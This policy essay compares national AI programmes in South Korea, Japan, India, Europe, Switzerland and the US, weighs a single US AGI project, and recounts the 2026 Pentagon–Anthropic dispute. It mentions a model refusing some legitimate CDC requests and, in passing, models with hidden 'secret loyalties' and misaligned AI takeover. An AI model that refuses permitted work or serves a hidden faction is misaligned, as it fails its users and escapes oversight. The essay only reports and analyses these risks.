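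A government can own part of a company without controlling it. An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, said the plan would combine about 5 trillion won of public money with 11 trillion from private investors. If ownership were proportional to investment, the state would hold less than a third of the company, and it would need special voting rights or contract terms to decide who could use the model. Park worried that setting up a company with 16 trillion won in capital might exclusively favour one particular group, and that raising the private money might burden firms. In October the ministry still hadn't decided whether to set up a new company.

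South Korea's parliament approved the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. According to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*, the budget includes 9.4 trillion won for AI, of which 4.6 trillion is for starting work on a world-class Korean model. That project is due to begin in March 2027. The older contest is continuing, with two finalists expected in February, who will be able to either join the frontier project or adapt their models to particular industries.

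Some experts doubt that South Korea needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model once it exists, which would leave the older project without a purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying twice for the same data. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes both, along with Bae's reply that the older project is meant to spread AI through industry and the public sector, while the new one is for cybersecurity threats and problems that nobody could solve before. Bae's distinction is less convincing because the older project also set out to rival the world's best models.

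### Who will buy the models?

Korean companies have also asked the government to be a customer. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants public bodies to buy commercial Korean AI services and build as few of their own chatbots as possible. A start-up with good technology but no track record finds it hard to win its first contract, and a government order would give it a delivery to show other buyers. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, wants the government to create early demand and judge its spending by how many companies grow and what they produce.

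South Korea's "AI for Everyone" programme has 250 billion won (about $190 million) to give the public a general chatbot and specialised agents that run on Korean models. The government chose three consortia to provide them, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT (서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*). The money covers the rental of around 2,000 B200 chips, enough for about 10 million users a day. South Korea is paying several suppliers for a service while also subsidising the development of the models behind it.

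The purchase is worth about a twentieth of the planned spending on the frontier model, so it probably won't have much effect on what developers build. But it does test whether millions of people choose to keep using the models, which the benchmarks and small user panels couldn't.

### Countries that spread the money more widely

Japan has funded more teams than South Korea and hasn't tried to find a single winner. Since February 2024 its economy ministry, METI, and the research agency NEDO have run GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which provides computing power for developing foundation models and brings the developers together in a community. The ministry selects projects again for each cycle of six to eight months, and the fourth cycle has 16 projects.

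A team that misses one cycle can apply for the next, so this design avoids the stigma of losing South Korea's contest. It also lets the ministry back small, industry-specific models that don't need 10,000 chips. But 16 projects that share one public budget are unlikely to include a frontier system. Japan seems to have reached a conclusion similar to South Korea's. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years supporting a new company that would build a large domestic model, with SoftBank and Preferred Networks among its likely backers.

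The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) for computing power, data, training, start-ups and models. It rents out GPUs at a subsidised price and has chosen 12 teams to build Indian models. Sarvam AI, the first of these, received access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, and in February 2026 it presented a model with 105 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Size isn't the same as ability, but Sarvam was aiming mainly for good performance in Indian languages and a low cost per user rather than trying to lead the world.

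European programmes have been smaller. In 2024, the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge chose four companies to share €1 million and 8 million hours of GPU time. One of them, the Latvian company Tilde, released a 30-billion-parameter model in 2025 that focuses on smaller European languages. SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, has started a more ambitious contest called Next Frontier AI, with about €125 million. SPRIND usually funds several teams at first and drops some after each stage, much as South Korea did. The contest's budget is about 4% of what South Korea plans to invest in its frontier project, so the winners will need private investors or a method that uses far less computing power.

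### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland built a model in its public institutions. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The project didn't need a contract or a subsidy, because the state already employed many of the researchers and owned the computer. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and training used up to 4,096 chips at once.

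Apertus comes closer to a public good than most AI models do. Its developers published the weights, the training method and the means to reconstruct the training data, so other researchers can use the model and check how the developers built it. They also left out material from websites that had asked AI developers not to collect it. A private developer has little reason to accept such a restriction if its rivals don't.

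When Apertus came out, it was more than a year behind an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1. In the developers' own tests of general language understanding, the larger version of Apertus scored 67.5%, about level with the 67.3% of the Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which dates from July 2024. The developers cared more about openness and wide language coverage, so this doesn't make the project a failure. But it does suggest that concentrating a country's resources in a single public project isn't enough to reach the frontier if those resources are too small, as Switzerland's were.

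### The Pentagon's four suppliers

In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes that applied the companies' models to military and administrative work. These included agents that could carry out tasks in several steps. The agreements were purchases in which the department paid to adapt and use the models, which the companies had already paid to develop and kept.

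The awards were smaller than their ceilings suggest. When the department announced OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, it initially committed only about $2 million. Even the combined maximum of $800 million is less than two days of Alphabet's planned investment for 2026, so the awards can hardly have changed how fast the four companies developed new models. A buyer with such a small share of the market can still get a good deal. The department got access to models that cost billions to develop and paid only for the additions it wanted.

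In December 2025 the US Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, a platform for its roughly three million military and civilian staff. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and the department soon arranged to add models from xAI and OpenAI. Having several suppliers became more important in 2026, when a dispute over the permitted uses of Anthropic's Claude led the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. No public evaluation has compared the four companies' prototypes, so outsiders can't tell whether the models have improved the staff's work.

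### Is there an American national project?

The best-known proposal for a government AGI project came in November 2024, when the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. The commission wanted Congress to authorise long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Despite the name, this was closer to procurement from many suppliers than to a single state laboratory.

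The US government's own large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, links the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI models for science. President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin it in November 2025. The next month, 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed agreements to work with the department on it. The programme might produce very capable scientific systems, but it leaves companies to develop general-purpose frontier models.

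Stargate is a privately funded plan to build data centres that supply OpenAI with computing power, though people sometimes describe it as a national project because Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX planned to invest up to $500 billion over four years. The investment gives the government no ownership of the models.

### What have the programmes produced?

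| Programme | Developers | Form of payment | Who owns the result | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, foundation models | Five at first, three left | GPUs, data and other support | The developers | Remaining teams scored 31–37 on the main index; Motif scored 47 |
| South Korea, frontier project | Not yet chosen | Equity with private matching | Probably a company with the state as part-owner | None yet |
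| Japan, GENIAC | 16 in the fourth cycle | Computing support | The developers | Three cycles completed |
| IndiaAI | 12 | Subsidised GPUs and other support | The developers | Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion weights |
| EU, Large AI Grand Challenge | Four | Prize money and computing time | The developers | Tilde released a model with 30 billion weights |
| SPRIND, Next Frontier AI | Several, then fewer | Staged funding | The developers | None yet |
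| Switzerland, Apertus | One public team | Public staff and computing | Open to everyone | About level with a model from 2024 |
| US Defense Department | Four | Purchase of prototypes | Developers keep the models, and the department gets use | Models available to staff; no public comparison |

South Korea's frontier project, SPRIND's contest, Japan's planned national company and GENIAC's fourth cycle are too new to judge. South Korea's older contest has run long enough to show which teams improved, but its final stage isn't over. Apertus is the easiest to assess because it is a finished model with published scores. The Defense Department's purchases are also old enough to assess, but only the department has the information needed.

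The outcomes don't show whether it is better to fund one developer or several. The highest-scoring model in South Korea's contest came from one of several subsidised teams, and the Swiss model came from a single public team, but the two differed in budget, purpose and date. A fairer test may come in 2027 and 2028 if South Korea publishes scores for its pooled frontier project and its two separate finalists on the same benchmarks, though the frontier project will have newer chips and about ten times as many as either finalist.

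## What are the risks of depending on one developer?

South Korea's pooled frontier project will still have competitors worldwide. Some people want the United States to go further and replace its competing companies with one national AGI project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner as a supporter of such an American-led "Manhattan project for AI".

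The AI governance researchers Davidson and Hadshar compare having one Western AGI project with having several. They use "centralising" to mean merging all the projects or shutting down all but the leader, which would take heavy government involvement and perhaps nationalisation. They treat "Western" as more or less American because they see no plausible AGI developers outside the United States and China.

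### Would one project slow the race?

A single American project would have no domestic rival. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to reduce the pressure to neglect safety, as many models of races predict, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Rival companies also compete for customers on safety, and they may scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

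The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power should speed up the work, and a country with a longer lead has more room to slow down later, when its systems become dangerous. Suppose the United States would build AGI in 24 months and China in 27. If pooling saves the Americans four months, their lead grows from three months to seven. But if China pools its own computing power in response and also saves four months, the lead returns to three months, and both countries have four fewer months to prepare. If China saves six months, the American lead shrinks to one month.

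The United States might also save less time than it hoped, because a huge government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A lead makes the world safer only if the government uses it to slow down, which would be politically hard after it had justified the project by the need to beat China. The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, but continued it after Germany surrendered.

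### Who would check a single project?

Davidson and Hadshar worry most about concentration of power. Without rivals, a single project would face fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else might get worse access to them. Because there is only one president, a single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could, which would make both less independent.

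At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Its members might give the AI "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies to serve them, which few people outside the project could detect. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that competition could make this easier in one way, because a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse to skip checks.

A supporter of a single project could argue that it would be easier to hold accountable, since Congress would have only one set of managers to question. The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for such oversight, because Congress funded it almost blindly. Bostrom notes that even Vice President Harry Truman didn't find out about it until President Roosevelt had died.

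The government might reduce these risks by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. But a government can drop its own rules. Competition is a more reliable safeguard than a promise to share, because a company that stops selling its best models loses customers to its competitors.

### Would fewer sites be easier to protect?

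Information security, which here mainly means preventing the theft of model weights, is probably the best practical argument for a single project. Such a project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government could give it the highest level of protection. If five companies each had a 10% chance of losing their weights, and the chances were independent, there would be a 41% chance of at least one theft. A single project would be less likely to have a theft as long as its own chance was below 41%. This comparison slightly overstates the single project's advantage, because a thief who broke into it would get the best model in the country, while a thief who broke into one of the five companies might get a much weaker one.

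Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project's weights to be harder to steal, but they expect serious attacks to begin earlier. A large enough project would have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. They think centralising would do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the resources and would have an even stronger motive. The government could also provide good security for several companies or require them to pay for it, although it might struggle to audit them.

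### Can one careful developer save everyone?

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay argues for having fewer projects even if developers aren't racing each other. The commenter compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned systems, which pursue the goals their developers intended, and misaligned ones. The commenter thinks that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so an aligned system built three months before a misaligned one would give little protection. On this view, the world should build as few AGIs as possible, inspect each one carefully, and use any aligned ones to improve the odds before building another.

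Davidson replies that one responsible developer could make everyone safer by sharing an alignment method, producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power, or showing that a careful company can compete. The commenter estimates that these events, if they happened, would have about a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. The commenter also doubts that companies would give valuable methods to their competitors.

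Davidson compares five developers, two of which have solved alignment, with a single developer that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. Which is better depends entirely on whether aligned systems can protect people from misaligned ones.

| | Five developers, two succeed | One developer, 40% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system is enough to cause disaster | Disaster is certain | 60% chance of disaster |
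| One aligned system is enough to prevent disaster | No disaster | 60% chance of disaster |

Davidson believes the second row is much closer to the truth now and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons that could end the world. If so, the case for a single project will get stronger as AI improves. A government would then have to judge when to centralise, and merging several huge companies would take time.

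The commenter adds that any regulation strict enough to work would amount to centralisation. Davidson uses "centralisation" only for an arrangement in which one project does all the pre-training, the long first stage of training a model. The distinction matters because a licensing body could refuse a dangerous training run, which would provide much of the control the commenter wants without one organisation owning all the most powerful systems.

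### What could reverse the verdict?

Davidson and Hadshar's main conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad, because its benefits probably don't outweigh the concentration of power. They say they could be wrong if:

- only a single project can be secure enough;
- the government can't regulate a race between companies;
- China can't speed up as much as the United States, perhaps because it lacks computing power;
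- somebody finds reliable checks on a single project;
- AI takeover or the spread of world-ending technology is a much greater danger than a coup;
- a good single project is easier to achieve than good regulation of several;
- centralisation is going to happen anyway.

Events since they wrote affect some of these. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on the companies' pace, so their hope that regulation will restrain the race looks less realistic. On the other hand, Chinese developers are only about three months behind the best public American models, which makes it more likely that China could match an American effort.

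The fifth point depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer a single project.

They give good reasons to doubt the last point. Rising costs may leave fewer developers but still more than one, because if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can make a profit with half the market. Governments can also get closely involved through contracts and partnerships.

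### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic were in a dispute over who controls a privately built system. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025, under terms that included bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in late 2025 to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two bans. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

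On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

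Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. A formal designation followed on 3 March. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Yet the day after the designation, he wrote to the company about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

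The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the procurement law behind the designation. Anthropic couldn't see, change or shut down a model the department was running, and the department tested each new model before using it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

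On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, on a parallel designation under a different law. It held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had stayed within the law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, two of the judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier were reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

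In practice, the rulings seem to leave Anthropic roughly where earlier provisional decisions put it in April. MeriTalk explained then that contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

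### Who depended on whom?

The Pentagon depended heavily on one supplier, despite having signed agreements with four in 2025. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". He said this would have been risky even without a dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals. In March the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. On 10 September, just over a week past that deadline, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved. So a government may hold several contracts and still have no substitute ready, and finding one can take half a year.

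Michael also said that some military users preferred the replacements, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. If Anthropic had been the only developer, the Pentagon couldn't have switched and would have had to accept the restrictions or force the company to drop them.

AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company may refuse to sell to the military but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". This principle is reasonable for a new contract but less persuasive as a complaint about Anthropic, because the department had accepted the two restrictions when it started using Claude, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

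The government's lawyers raised one concern that no contract clause could remove, which was that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral views into a model before delivering it. Training can also limit a buyer without bad intent. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, the model refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But this concern applies to every supplier of a closed model, so it is a better argument for testing and alternatives than for excluding one company.

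Anthropic was exposed too. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with doubts, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to another model. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can threaten the supplier's other sales as well as stop buying. This makes it harder for the supplier to refuse the government's demands, because it relies on those other sales when it does.

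### Four remedies

Under public ownership, no company could withhold a system the state relies on. But no company could refuse the state's requests either, so officials would set their own limits on surveillance and weapons. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a narrower public project that does only pre-training and safety testing, and must share models close to the frontier with several private companies. This would spread the benefits, but someone would still have to make the project keep sharing its models.

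Bostrom proposes spreading ownership instead. AGI companies would sell shares to people and governments worldwide, perhaps up to 20% to any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom hopes that rival countries would then have less reason to race and that powerful shareholders would defend the arrangement. He is neutral on whether there should be one such company or several.

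Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he estimates 0.96 for the state project and 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. But spreading ownership wouldn't necessarily spread control, because some shares can carry more votes than others. In one of his illustrations, some shares carry 1,000 votes and the rest carry one. If founders held 1% of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else's shares had one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says voting rights should ideally be widely spread too. A harder problem is whether anyone would believe the host government's promises, given how quickly Hegseth threatened to take control of Anthropic's product.

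A public option is a state-run system that competes with private ones. No company could withdraw it, and it would keep some expertise inside the government. But Switzerland's public model, Apertus, was more than a year behind comparable private models when it was released, so a public option might be adequate for routine office work but useless for the tasks a military depends on most. Bringing a public option to the frontier would add another developer to the race, which helps only if that developer is unusually careful.

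The cheapest remedy is to keep systems portable and a second supplier ready, as the Pentagon is now trying to do. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals began calling small AI companies after the break with Anthropic. A buyer would do better to test replacements before a dispute begins and to require the supplier to help with any handover, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to do.

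A second supplier keeps one company from vetoing how a government uses AI, but it doesn't protect the public if the government misuses it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The more suppliers a government has, the more easily it can choose the one with the fewest restrictions, so legislators have to set any limit that should apply to all of them.
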